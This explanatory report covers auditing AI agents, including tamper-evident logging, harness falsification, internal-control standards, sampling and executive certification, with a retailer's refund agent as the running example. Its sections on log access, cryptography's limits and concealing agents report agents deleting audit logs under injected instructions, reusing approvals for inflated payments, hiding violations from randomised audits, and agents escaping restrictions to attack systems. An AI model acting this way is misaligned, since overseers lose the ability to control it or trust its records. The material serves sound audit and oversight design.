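A checker may find no errors because it cannot detect them, so Shaw repeated the database crash five times with a setting that lets the database confirm an entry before it reaches the disk. This time, seven decisions that the service had already given were missing from the chain, at least one in every run. All five chains still passed verification, so an auditor with only the chain would have found nothing wrong. The checker found the losses only because the client had kept its own list.

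The zero in the main test is encouraging but limited evidence. Losses are most likely in the fraction of a second around a fault, so the strength of the evidence depends more on the number of crashes (five) than on the number of decisions (125,112). Shaw built both the service and the checker, ran everything on one laptop, and did not test a power cut or a dishonest administrator. The seven losses tested only whether the checker could find missing decisions, since nobody deliberately added duplicate or invented entries.

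### Recorded does not mean carried out

Storing the record first creates the opposite error, in which the log contains permission for something that never happened. Besides the 287 recorded requests that got no answer, Shaw counted 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, that arrived more than two seconds after the request. The product's client software waits only two seconds, so by then it would already have refused the call or gone ahead without permission, depending on its settings.

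An auditor should rely on the log's separate payment entry to tell whether the money went out. Shaw suggests sending the client's deadline with each request, so that the service refuses to record a decision that would arrive too late. The tested version did not do this.

Retries can cause another error. If a payment goes out but a crash loses the confirmation, the software may be unable to determine whether to try again. Arslan acknowledges that Janus can then deliver the same call twice, because it keeps a unique number for each payment but doesn't pass that number to the receiving tool. The retailer should send such a number with every refund and choose a payment company that ignores requests with a repeated number.

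### What the published speeds measure

Storing the log entry before answering slows each decision. In Shaw's tests at low load, storage took about 45% of the time the service spent on each decision. One customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second while 99% of answers arrived within half a second, though the rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 across five repetitions.

The limit comes mostly from the chain, because each entry needs the hash of the one before it and the service therefore handles an organisation's entries one at a time. Each entry held up the queue for about 13 milliseconds, only about 2.5 of which were spent waiting for the disk. Most of the rest probably went on exchanging messages with the database and preparing the entry. Four organisations with separate chains together got about 3.1 times as many decisions as one. A distant database makes the queue much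 slower, and with 100 milliseconds added to each exchange, the service managed only about one decision a second.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that checks tool calls before they run and adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each. The steps listed in that timing are extracting the text of the call, sending it to the gate, scanning it for risks and checking it against the rules. Waiting for a record to be stored isn't among them. Nian and colleagues cite the result as evidence that tamper-evident records are practical, but it only shows that checking adds little delay and doesn't establish the same for durable logging.

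Beshane measured both ways of logging in one prototype. The prototype handled 27,193 requests a second when it left each signed record in the operating system's memory, and about 242 when it waited for every record to reach the disk. The median delay when waiting for the disk was 16 milliseconds, much of it queueing. That median rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker sending requests to 32 with eight, while the number of requests per second barely changed.

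| System | Reported speed | What the measurement covers | Record on disk before the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 8.3 ms median per call | Text extraction, a round trip to the gate, risk scan, rule check | Not among the timed steps |
| Beshane, in memory | 27,193 requests a second | Rule check, record and signature in one program | No |
| Beshane, on disk | About 242 requests a second | The same, plus a disk write for each record | Yes |
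| Arslan | 5.39 ms median per step at low load | Proposal, rule check, record, final commit | Yes, though the test's virtual disk may have confirmed too early |
| Shaw | 58.5 decisions a second per organisation | A whole service with database, cache and rule engine | Yes |

These numbers can't be used to rank the systems because they come from different machines and measure different things. Beshane's 242 comes from one program writing to its own disk, whereas Shaw's 58.5 reflects several exchanges with a separate database and a limit on slow answers.

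The cryptography adds little delay in any of these systems. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports that adding an entry to a hash chain takes 0.73 microseconds and saving it to disk takes about a millisecond, but its design leaves out the save to disk. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) adds about 0.2 milliseconds for cryptography and writes its log in the background. Both logs can therefore lose their newest entries in a crash. A buyer comparing these products should ask whether the record is on disk by the time the agent gets its answer.

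Speed hardly matters to the retailer, whose 5,000 refunds a week come to about one every two minutes. Even the slowest of Shaw's five repetitions allowed 19 decisions a second. Speed matters more to a company with thousands of agents that each make hundreds of tool calls, all logged in a single chain.

### When logging fails

A company must decide in advance what its agents do when the log is unavailable. A fail-closed system blocks any action it can't log, while a fail-open system lets the action proceed and, if well designed, leaves a note that a record is missing.

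Suppose the retailer's log database goes down for 20 minutes. At the average rate, about ten customers ask for refunds in that time. If the system fails closed, they wait, and some complain. If it fails open, they get their money, but the retailer may never be able to show why each payment went where it did. In a system like Shaw's, the same service checks the rules and records the decision, so failing open also suspends the $500 limit and would let a mistaken $5,000 refund through.

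Shaw tested the fail-closed and fail-open settings with the product's real client software, in 17,810 calls with and without faults. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded permission. When the database crashed, 199 of 2,183 fail-closed calls did not run. All 1,888 fail-open calls ran, but for 62 of them the only record was a note on the client's disk that no decision existed. When the cache crashed, 65 fail-open calls had both a decision and such a note, because the decision arrived after the client had stopped waiting. An auditor who added the number of decisions to the number of notes would count those calls twice.

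Failing closed is the better choice for refunds, since a customer can wait 20 minutes and a wrong payment is hard to recover. But when an agent blocks stolen credit cards, every minute of delay lets a thief spend more, so the company might let that agent fail open and review the gaps in the log afterwards. Attackers can exploit either choice by disabling the log, which stops a fail-closed business and lets them act unrecorded in a fail-open one.

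If the system blocks only payments when logging fails, lookups can go unrecorded. In the refund case, the agent made its mistake during the lookup, so a log of payments alone would not explain it. The retailer could prevent this gap by refusing any payment whose lookup has no stored record.

Some companies may fail open without having chosen to. The product Shaw tested fails open by default, and Shaw's results for fail-closed calls apply only after someone changes that setting. Shaw also cites the operators of a language model gateway, who reported that their first background logging queue silently lost data in live use. Open Policy Agent, a widely used rule engine, discards its oldest decision log entries when the memory set aside for them is full. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which any tool call without a log entry counts as a defect, even during a fault. It describes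 a test for this standard but reports no results yet.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

These protections do little if the agent can delete the log. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an agent summarising customer feedback. A hidden instruction in one comment causes the agent to send the database a command that reads the list of users and then deletes the audit log table. The command works if the agent's database account has permission to delete that table. Agents under test have also falsified records of their own activity.

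The agent therefore needs an account that cannot write to the log at all. A separate process should write the entries, using its own account and a signing key that the agent cannot read. Approvals need the same separation. In Arslan's system, each person or program signs its answer, so that an agent can't approve its own payment. In one early test, though, the agent's part of the system could read the approving program's key. The signatures were all valid, but the agent could have made them. Arslan has since given each part only its own key.

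Even when the model has no access to the log, the software around it usually does. This software, known as the harness, passes the model's tool calls to the tools and records what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all of them. Thirteen gave outsiders no way to check the record, and the other three kept only a log that the harness itself wrote.

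A test of what a hash chain adds used a harness altered to write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

Logs can also have gaps without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one other reason left gaps in 19 of 28 runs that the researchers had not tampered with.

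Careful reading often fails to reveal that a record has been altered. In one study, researchers changed one passage in each of 115 records, then asked three AI models and a panel of people to identify the altered records. The most reliable model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. The people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

A second, independent record worked much better. Dai and colleagues placed one logger between the harness and the model and another where the harness acted on the computer, both outside the harness's control. They then compared these logs with the harness's own record. Using rules fixed in advance, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about added or changed text in 84 untouched records. In 11 cases, the harness told the model that a failed software test had passed. The record of the conversation contained the same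 false result, but the second logger captured the computer's report of the failure, which revealed the alteration in every case.

The comparison also has weak points. A model given the rules got 35 false passages past the check by reusing genuine sentences from the record, although a one-line fix stopped this in the next round. The experiments covered only coding tasks of at most seven minutes. Still, the principle applies to the refund case, where the payment company already keeps an independent record of where the money went. The model's provider may also have an independent record. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the researchers' log exactly.

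### What cryptography cannot fix

A signed log can still contain false information. Arslan had a language model read 50 invented loan applications and extract the amount requested. The lending limit was €5,000. One application asked for €40,000 but contained an instruction to report €4,000. The model followed the instruction, and all the automatic checks then used the lower figure. In a follow-up run that replaced the model's judgement with automatic approval, the system paid four applications whose recorded amounts the original text did not support. The log passed verification, and anyone could recompute each decision from it, but those amounts were already wrong when they were recorded.

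Arslan also found that after a person approved a payment of 100, the agent could change the request to 1,000,000 and still use the approval. The system had passed its own audit because the audit checked each decision separately and missed the change between them. Arslan fixed the fault by tying each approval to the exact request. The retailer's approvals for refunds above $500 need the same protection.

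Actions that bypass the logging software leave no entry in the log. Yuan and colleagues' gate does not cover calls made outside their software, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder is not guaranteed to receive every event. If a developer gives the refund agent a password for the payment system, the agent can pay customers directly, and its log will look complete without those payments. The best defence is to keep the password in the logging service, so that the agent has no other way to reach the payment system. The retailer should also compare the log with the payment company's statement each month.

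Tampering is hardest to detect when a company controls every copy of the log, because it can write a new history, sign it with its own key and present it as the original. Beshane likewise excludes an attacker who replaces the software, keys and logs together, or who restores an older version of the log that is still valid. Only a record held by someone else can expose these changes, such as an auditor's checkpoint, a provider's copy, or a signed receipt like those Beshane's prototype issues for each decision. If the customer had such a receipt for the refund, the retailer would have to produce the matching entry or explain why it couldn't. The retailer must still keep the full entries, since checkpoints and receipts contain only hashes of them.

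## Testing whether controls over agents work

A complete, unaltered log lets the retailer show what its refund agent did, but it does not show that controls such as the $500 approval limit and the payee rule work. Public companies face the same problem with their financial controls every year and have a settled method for it. Management usually works from a framework by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and finance associations. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) describes it as the most commonly used framework for this purpose. The outside auditor follows *AS 2201*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and must use the same framework as management.

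COSO's 2013 framework groups 17 principles under five components. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), which applies the framework to AI, lists the components as control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. To put these into practice, a company has to hold people accountable, identify what could go wrong, set up checks, get information to the people who need it, and keep testing whether the checks still work.

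### From the accounts down to one refund

An auditor under AS 2201 starts from the financial statements and works down to individual controls. The auditor first identifies the accounts that could contain a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to investors. For each account, the auditor asks what could go wrong, then chooses to test the controls that address those risks. The auditor doesn't have to test other controls. If refunds are a large item for the retailer, the risks include payments for goods that nobody returned and payments to the wrong person.

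To understand the process, the auditor usually does a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin to the accounts and questioning the staff at each important step. No staff carry out the refund agent's steps, so the auditor has to read the log entries and question the person responsible for the refund rule.

The auditor then tests the design and operation of each chosen control. To test design, the auditor determines whether the control would do its job if everyone operated it as prescribed. If the retailer's payee check compares only surnames, it fails on design because it will approve a refund to another customer with the same surname even when it runs perfectly. To test operation, the auditor determines whether the control runs as designed. The PCAOB ranks the methods, from weakest to strongest evidence, as asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the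 control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself. For the $450 refund, the auditor would use the return record to work out independently who should have received the money, then compare the answer with the payment.

An auditor also can't conclude that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts. A retailer with no misdirected refunds last year may have a good payee check, or it may have had few customers with similar names.

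### Grades of failure

Under AS 2201, the severity of a control failing depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be, not on whether one has happened.

| Grade | Definition | Possible refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control's design or operation does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time | A supervisor approves three refunds above $500 without opening the orders |
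| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting | The payee check stops for a month in one region and nobody notices |
| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that controls will miss a material misstatement | The agent can pay refunds with no matching sale, and nobody compares the totals |

Several small deficiencies in the same account can add up to a material weakness. Another control can reduce the severity of a deficiency, but only if it is precise enough to catch a material error. The retailer's monthly comparison with the payment company's statement would not make up for a broken payee check, because both records would show $450 going to Customer B. A single material weakness requires the auditor to give an adverse opinion on the company's controls. However, the PCAOB accepts that an effective control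 may sometimes fail.

This scale measures harm to investors, which limits its use for agents. Suppose a retailer makes a million refunds a year, averaging $60, and 0.5% go to the wrong customer. The misdirected payments total $300,000, which a large company's auditor could reasonably treat as immaterial, yet 5,000 customers did not get their refunds. AS 2201 has no scale for harm to customers, staff or data, so a company that uses this method for its agents needs to add one.

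### Testing a program once

Many financial controls are already automatic, and auditors test these less than controls performed by people. IT general controls, which apply across a company's computer systems, make this possible. They cover access (who can use or alter a program), change management (who approves and tests changes) and operations (whether programs run when they should).

A conventional program that blocks refunds above $500 applies the same rule every time, so the auditor might test it with one refund of $499 and another of $501. In later years, the auditor can rely on those results without repeating the test, provided the general controls still work and the program has not changed. The PCAOB calls this benchmarking. The auditor also has to consider the data the program uses, since someone could raise the limit to $5,000 in a settings table without changing the program. The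 auditor eventually has to test the control again, after a period that depends on the circumstances.

The refund agent's choice of customer doesn't qualify, because the model can pick the right order one day and the wrong one the next from the same request. One correct result is therefore weak evidence that the next will be correct. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when the vendor doesn't let the buyer alter the code. But when the provider hosts the model, the provider may update it without the change appearing in the retailer's own change records.

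An agent can also start making errors without any change to the model. In one of COSO's example cases, an accounting team used AI to record expected expenses based on past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model did not detect the change and stopped recording the monthly expense. Staff found the omission when they compared the month's figures with what they expected.

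Controls that work on one model may fail on another. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez put pairs of AI pricing agents in a simulated market, where such agents' prices tend to drift above the competitive level. They compared three kinds of oversight: logging alone, asking the agent to revise a price once, and vetoing the price. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, while revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three. These models come from different companies, and updating a single model might change a control's effect less, but a deployer cannot assume that without testing.

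AS 2201 lets a company's auditor rely on a report by an outside service provider's auditor if the report includes tests of how the controls operated. The company's auditor must check what period the report covers and ask what has changed since. Such a report could show that a model provider controls access to its servers and approves its updates properly, but not that the model picks the right customer in this retailer's database. The retailer has to test that itself, preferably on a model version that the provider agrees to keep fixed, and repeat the test before moving to a new version.

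The retailer can regain much of the shortcut by moving decisions out of the model. If conventional code outside the agent enforces the $500 limit, the auditor can benchmark that code even if the model behaves erratically.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO released its guidance on February 23, 2026. It keeps the 2013 framework and adapts it to software that can be confidently wrong, changes often and repeats its errors at scale. It mainly advises treating AI outputs as "claims requiring validation". Deloitte recommends reading the guidance as an extension of the framework, not as a rulebook.

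The guidance sorts uses of AI into eight types by what the software does, such as extracting data, processing transactions or carrying out multi-step tasks. It starts with governance and an inventory of every use, including tools that staff adopted without permission, because a company can't test controls over an agent it doesn't know about. The company then assesses the risks, designs controls, introduces them, monitors the results and repeats the cycle.

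COSO's most relevant advice for a refund agent is to control prompts, thresholds and data sources like other critical settings, with version histories, approvals and a way to restore the old version. The company should reassess the risks before any significant change takes effect, even if the vendor made it. Where the stakes are high, the company should keep enough detail for an investigation, including prompts, outputs, model version and parameters. In COSO's accounting example, an agent posts entries on its own only when its confidence in a match exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. Other entries go to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and someone checks a sample of the results afterwards.

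COSO also considers a company to be relying on AI for a financial control if management uses the AI's output as part of the evidence that the control works. A supervisor who approves a $700 refund after reading only the agent's summary is relying on the AI, but one who opens the order and checks the payee is not. A company that relies on AI needs more evidence: the prompt, configuration and model version, the reasons for choosing the sample, and a record of how staff resolved exceptions.

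Because outputs vary, COSO expects that companies may replace pass-or-fail tests with ranges of acceptable performance for matters such as accuracy, data leakage and bias. COSO leaves each company to set its own figures. For example, a retailer might decide to accept that up to 0.5% of refunds go to the wrong payee, and would then have to show that the agent stays within that limit. Deloitte also warns that "set-and-forget" does not work, and suggests tracking measures such as how often people override the AI.

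### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor picks n refunds at random and finds that all of them went to the right person. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one sample in 20 would be clean. The table applies the formula to a million refunds a year.

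| Refunds tested, no failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Wrong refunds a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 113,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound, but the sample is too small to show it. To support a tolerance of 0.5%, the retailer needs about 600 tests with no failures. If the provider updates the model every quarter, the retailer needs another 600 for each version. A single failure in 60 tests raises the upper bound from 4.9% to 7.7%.

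The formula assumes that the tester recognises every failure. Participants in Dai and colleagues' experiment flagged only 37% of the altered records they read. If auditors noticed wrong refunds at the same rate, 60 tests in which they found no failures would support an upper bound of about 13% on the failure rate.

Agents' mistakes also tend to cluster in particular kinds of cases. Suppose an agent issues one million refunds a year, 1% of them involve two customers with similar names, and the agent gets half of these wrong. That makes 5,000 wrong refunds a year, yet a random sample of 60 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The auditor could instead draw the 60 from refunds where the agent's search returned two matches, and would almost certainly find the fault. This requires a log that records the number of matches.

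### Checking every refund by machine

For a rule like the payee rule, the retailer can check every refund instead of a sample. A short program can compare each refund's payee with the customer on the return record and stop any mismatch before the money leaves. This catches rare and clustered errors that a sample would miss. Since the program is conventional software, the auditor can also benchmark it. Checking everything makes most sense when the volume is high, even rare errors are costly, and the log contains the fields the rule needs. Sampling by people remains useful for rules that call for judgement, such as a rule that goodwill payments must be reasonable.

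A checking program also makes errors. It may block a legitimate refund because a customer has two accounts, or approve a wrong one because the return record is wrong. Suppose 5,000 of the million refunds are wrong, and the checker catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the correct ones. It raises 4,750 true alarms and 9,950 false ones, and misses 250 wrong refunds. If staff spend five minutes on each alarm, they need 1,225 hours, about two-thirds of it for checking correct refunds.

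Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop looking carefully. The consultants Chaudhry and Saxena (2026), in *Internal Controls Over Generative AI*, give an illustrative scenario in which staff start dismissing a fraud detector's alerts in bulk, and a manager exploits this to send $340,000 to an invented supplier. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion in a theoretical model of a regulator and a firm that keeps changing its violations to avoid detection. In their model, a moderate increase in AI monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing the total harm. When people with little time must review the flags, the false alarm rate matters as much as how intensively the regulator monitors.

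Checks that need judgement may require another AI model, which is harder to trust than a payee comparison. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so METR used AI to read them. The analysis cost roughly $400,000 in model fees, and METR still reported doubts about the AI's reliability. If the retailer used AI to check refunds, it would need people to review samples of both the refunds the AI passed and those it flagged.

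### Separation of duties between agents

Separation of duties means that no one can both make a payment and approve it. Stealing then takes two dishonest people, and a mistake goes through only if both people miss it. AS 2201 recognises that small companies may have too few staff for this, and tells the auditor to evaluate the controls they use instead.

An agent that approves refunds may not be an independent check on the agent that proposes them if both run on the same model. Suppose the first agent gets 2% of refunds wrong. If the second catches nine in ten of these errors, the error rate falls to 0.2%. If it tends to misread orders in the same way as the first and catches just two in ten, the rate falls only to 1.6%. In both cases the log shows a proposal and an approval for every refund, so the company can't tell from the log how many errors the second agent catches.

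*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers a case in which one agent audits another from the same model family. A hidden instruction that stopped one from raising a warning would probably stop the other too. The paper adds that models tend to prefer their own family's phrasing, which makes them poor judges of its work. It grades this arrangement 0 on its scale, no better than an agent that reviews itself. The paper reasons from an example and doesn't measure how often both agents fail together. COSO lists comparison across independent models as one way to validate outputs, but two different models can still make the same mistake if both read the same confusing order record.

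Running the two agents on different models doesn't help if they share an account or a signing key, because the first agent could then approve its own refunds, as the agent in Arslan's early test could have done.

Companies also need to separate the duties of the people who set up and oversee the agents. An employee who writes the prompts for both agents effectively controls both sides of every refund. COSO advises companies to separate the power to configure an AI system from the power to approve its outputs. It also warns that an agent that assigns work to others may create conflicts, for instance by sending a request for approval back to whoever made it. Companies should simulate changes to these routing rules before using them.

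### What happens when people review agents' work

Human review after the fact also has weaknesses. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test how well agents do routine scientific work. In one task, an agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the true average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the fault only when they looked at how the agent had reached the answer.

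A refund agent that always picks the first match in a search could pass in the same way, because it pays the right person whenever that person is listed first. An auditor who checks only where the money went would see a run of correct refunds. The agent would start to fail when the database sorted its results differently.

Reading an agent's steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about US presidents' birthplaces, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer needs half an hour to read it, and a sample of 60 such tasks would take 30 hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that even when every agent's log is clear, the planning and discussion behind a decision are spread across several logs, so the reviewer has to combine them to reconstruct the decision.

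The laboratory's lead researcher, whom the study calls Ryo, had a quicker way to catch some errors. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so Ryo plotted both and looked for that pattern before trusting the rest of the analysis. Refund reviewers could similarly compare the names on the return and the payment side by side. But a quick check can miss errors that leave the pattern intact. For example, an agent at the laboratory could shift every label by one video frame when moving data between two programming languages that start counting from different numbers, and the plot would still look plausible.

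This fieldwork doesn't measure how often reviewers miss failures, and few companies have reviewers as expert as these scientists. Passi and Singh also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people become complacent. They want companies to give reviewers enough time, training and authority. AS 2201 similarly treats a control as deficient if the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do so effectively.

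### Agents that conceal violations

So far, audits have served to find and fix an agent's unintentional mistakes. An agent that breaks a rule because doing so serves its objective may also respond to the audit. The economists Gans and Holden (2026) model this case in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much to conceal, for example by rewriting its command history. The provider chooses how often to audit, how heavily to penalise a violation, and what objective to train into the agent.

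A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the main result. The agent gains 10 points for a violation, loses 100 for a penalty, and gets 0 for the authorised action. An audit always detects a violation that the agent doesn't conceal. If the agent conceals a violation, it loses 4 points, but an audit then has only a one in five chance of finding the evidence.

| Chance of an audit | Value of an open violation | Value of a concealed violation | What the agent does | Chance of catching it |
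|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 5.6 | Violates openly | 2% |
| 8% | 2 | 4.4 | Violates and conceals | 1.6% |
| 31% | −21 | −0.2 | Takes the authorised action | No violation to catch |

When the chance of an audit rises from 2% to 8%, the chance of catching this agent falls. The extra audits would still deter an agent that gained only 3 points from a violation. But the violations that remain are better hidden, and a company that sees fewer detections could wrongly conclude that its agents are behaving better. Gans and Holden also find that more frequent audits can increase the harm from an agent that keeps committing violations.

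Stopping every violation requires an audit probability of at least

(g − c) / (d × F)

for every way the agent could conceal. Here g is its gain, c the cost of concealment, d the chance that an audit finds the evidence, and F the penalty. In the example, the open violation requires 10% and the concealed one 30%. A penalty ten times as large would reduce the 30% to 3%, so rare audits with severe penalties can work. But if the agent can erase the evidence completely for less than it gains, d is zero and no penalty or number of audits will deter it.

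Gans and Holden give three conditions under which rare random audits deter every type of agent. The evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must be unable to learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and it must be possible to impose a penalty larger than the loss of the task's reward. If the agent can spend resources to find out whether an audit is coming, larger penalties can't lower the required audit rate below a certain minimum. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore the most vulnerable to an agent that investigates them first.

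Gans and Holden apply the model to the Hugging Face incident. Many of the agents had already obtained the test's answers by unauthorised means. They kept attacking other systems, partly to defeat a check they expected OpenAI to make on how they had obtained the answers. No such check existed. The worst penalty they expected was disqualification, which meant they would lose only the credit for the task. According to Gans and Holden, the evidence of the main violation survived, but the penalty was too small and the agents had reason to learn about a grader that OpenAI had fixed in advance.

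The model assumes that the agent understands the odds of an audit, weighs gains against penalties and responds to penalties in the way the provider intends. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not change what an agent prefers, and that an agent using the provider's resources to conceal its actions may give up nothing to do so. They fitted the model to the incident afterwards, so the incident doesn't test it. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that the result is a theoretical prediction, not a measured failure rate.

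A deployer such as the retailer usually can't set the penalties in a model's training, but it can change the other conditions. It can deny the agent access to the log and choose each week's sample only after the week has ended, so the agent can't adjust to it. AS 2201 tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. The retailer can also reduce the gain from a violation. If it scores the agent only on refunds completed, an agent that can't find the order scores higher by paying somebody than by stopping. Counting a referral to a human as a success removes that advantage.

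## Who signs for the controls and who checks the signature

The retailer can test its refund agent every week, but customers and investors never see the results and have little reason to trust the retailer's account of them. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, two senior officers sign for a public company's financial controls, an outside accounting firm checks those controls at larger companies, and a public body inspects the firm. AI developers have begun to copy parts of this arrangement.

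### What the two officers certify

The chief executive and the chief financial officer each state in a Section 302 certification that they have read the quarterly or annual report and that, to their knowledge, it contains nothing materially false or misleading and presents the company's finances fairly. They also state that they designed the controls so that important information reaches them, and that they evaluated the controls within the 90 days before the report. They must have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about every significant deficiency and material weakness, and about any fraud by anyone with a significant role in the controls. The fraud clause has no minimum amount, so a $50 theft by the manager who runs the refund controls would count.

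Section 906 requires a shorter statement that the report complies with securities law and presents the company's condition fairly. Its criminal penalties depend on what the officer knew, which can be hard to prove. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rules. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty in a $2.7 billion accounting fraud. The defence argued that they had hidden the fraud from Scrushy, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

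An officer's claim of ignorance is more plausible when an agent did the work, because the officer may not know what the agent did across thousands of automated refunds. Two parts of the Act limit this excuse. Officers must certify that the controls bring important information to senior management, and an officer who never arranged to hear about the agent's errors cannot truthfully sign that. Under Section 304, if a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the chief executive and finance chief must repay a year's bonuses and profits from share sales. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that this applies even when the misconduct was someone else's. It is unclear whether an agent's error could count as misconduct if no employee did anything wrong.

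### Passing the question down the company

No finance chief can check every control, so many companies use sub-certification, which the Act does not require. Each manager signs a similar statement about one area, and the officers rely on these when they sign their own. At the retailer, the owner of the refund rule would sign a statement that the $500 limit and the payee check were in effect all quarter. The head of payments would sign one covering several such owners, and the finance chief would rely on it.

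A chain of signatures is only as reliable as the evidence that the lowest-level signer examined. A manager of 20 clerks overhears complaints and notices who is struggling, but the owner of a refund agent learns only what appears in the log and its alerts. The sub-certification should therefore name the evidence that the owner examined.

Forty managers may sign for 40 agents that all run on the same model. If the provider's update makes that model worse at telling similar names apart, all 40 statements may become wrong on the same day, a problem that human departments rarely have. The finance chief therefore can't treat the signatures as 40 independent opinions, and someone has to sign separately for the choice of model and for each change of version.

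### The outside auditor and its inspector

Under Section 404(b), the outside auditor gives its own opinion on whether the controls were effective at the end of the year. The company has to include that opinion in its annual report, so the auditor can contradict the officers in public.

The Act restricts the mixture of advice and auditing that Andersen sold to Enron. An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial computer systems or run its internal audit. The lead partner on an audit must be replaced after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief, the firm can't audit that client for a year. Independent directors on the audit committee, rather than the executives whose work is under review, hire and oversee the auditor and set its fee. But the company still pays that fee, and an auditor that displeases its clients may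 lose business.

The PCAOB exists partly because of that weakness. It inspects firms with more than 100 public company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose audits and read the working papers, which investors never see. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. It is funded mainly by fees on public companies, so it does not depend on the firms it inspects. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

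Before 2002 the large accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte & Touche reviewed Andersen's audit practice in 2001 and gave it a clean report, shortly before Andersen admitted to shredding Enron documents.

### What an officer could sign about a refund agent

An officer cannot truthfully certify that the refund agent is reliable, or that it will follow the payee rule next quarter. No test supports either statement, and the model may change. An officer can certify what the controls around the agent did over a stated period. Suppose the retailer has moved both of its refund rules into ordinary programs outside the model. A narrow but useful certification might then read:

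1. The undersigned is responsible for the controls over refunds that the company's refund agent issues.
2. The log contains 65,000 refunds from 1 July to 30 September. Two programs outside the agent checked each of them. One stopped any refund above $500 without a supervisor's approval, and the other stopped any refund to someone other than the customer on the return record.
3. Staff tested both programs in September and found that they worked as designed.
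4. The payment company's statement contains 14 refunds that are missing from the log. The annex lists them, and staff are investigating.
5. The model version changed once, on 12 August. Staff repeated the tests before the agent used the new version.
6. The undersigned has told the auditor about every known failure of these controls and any known fraud by the people who run them.
7. This statement does not cover errors in the return records, lookups that led to no payment, or the agent's reasons for choosing a customer.

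An auditor can check the first five points against records. The company's lawyers would probably want to delete the fourth, but readers need it most, because 14 unlogged refunds suggest that something can reach the payment system without passing the checks.

The seventh point guards against records that are genuine but incomplete. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a monitoring service that took fingerprints of web pages. It found that 74 pages had come back at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its software would read. The fingerprints were correct, but they may have covered only the first part of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out.

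Such a certification would be valuable because a named person has to ask the questions every quarter and takes a risk by answering them falsely. It would be of fairly little use to a wronged customer, since it would not show whether that customer's own refund went missing.

### The White House accord and the state laws

No comparable certification exists yet for companies that deploy agents. The nearest developments concern companies that build the most capable models, and they address catastrophic risk rather than actions such as refunds. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that closely resemble those of a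 public company. The accord set no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists some that the companies have since agreed to.

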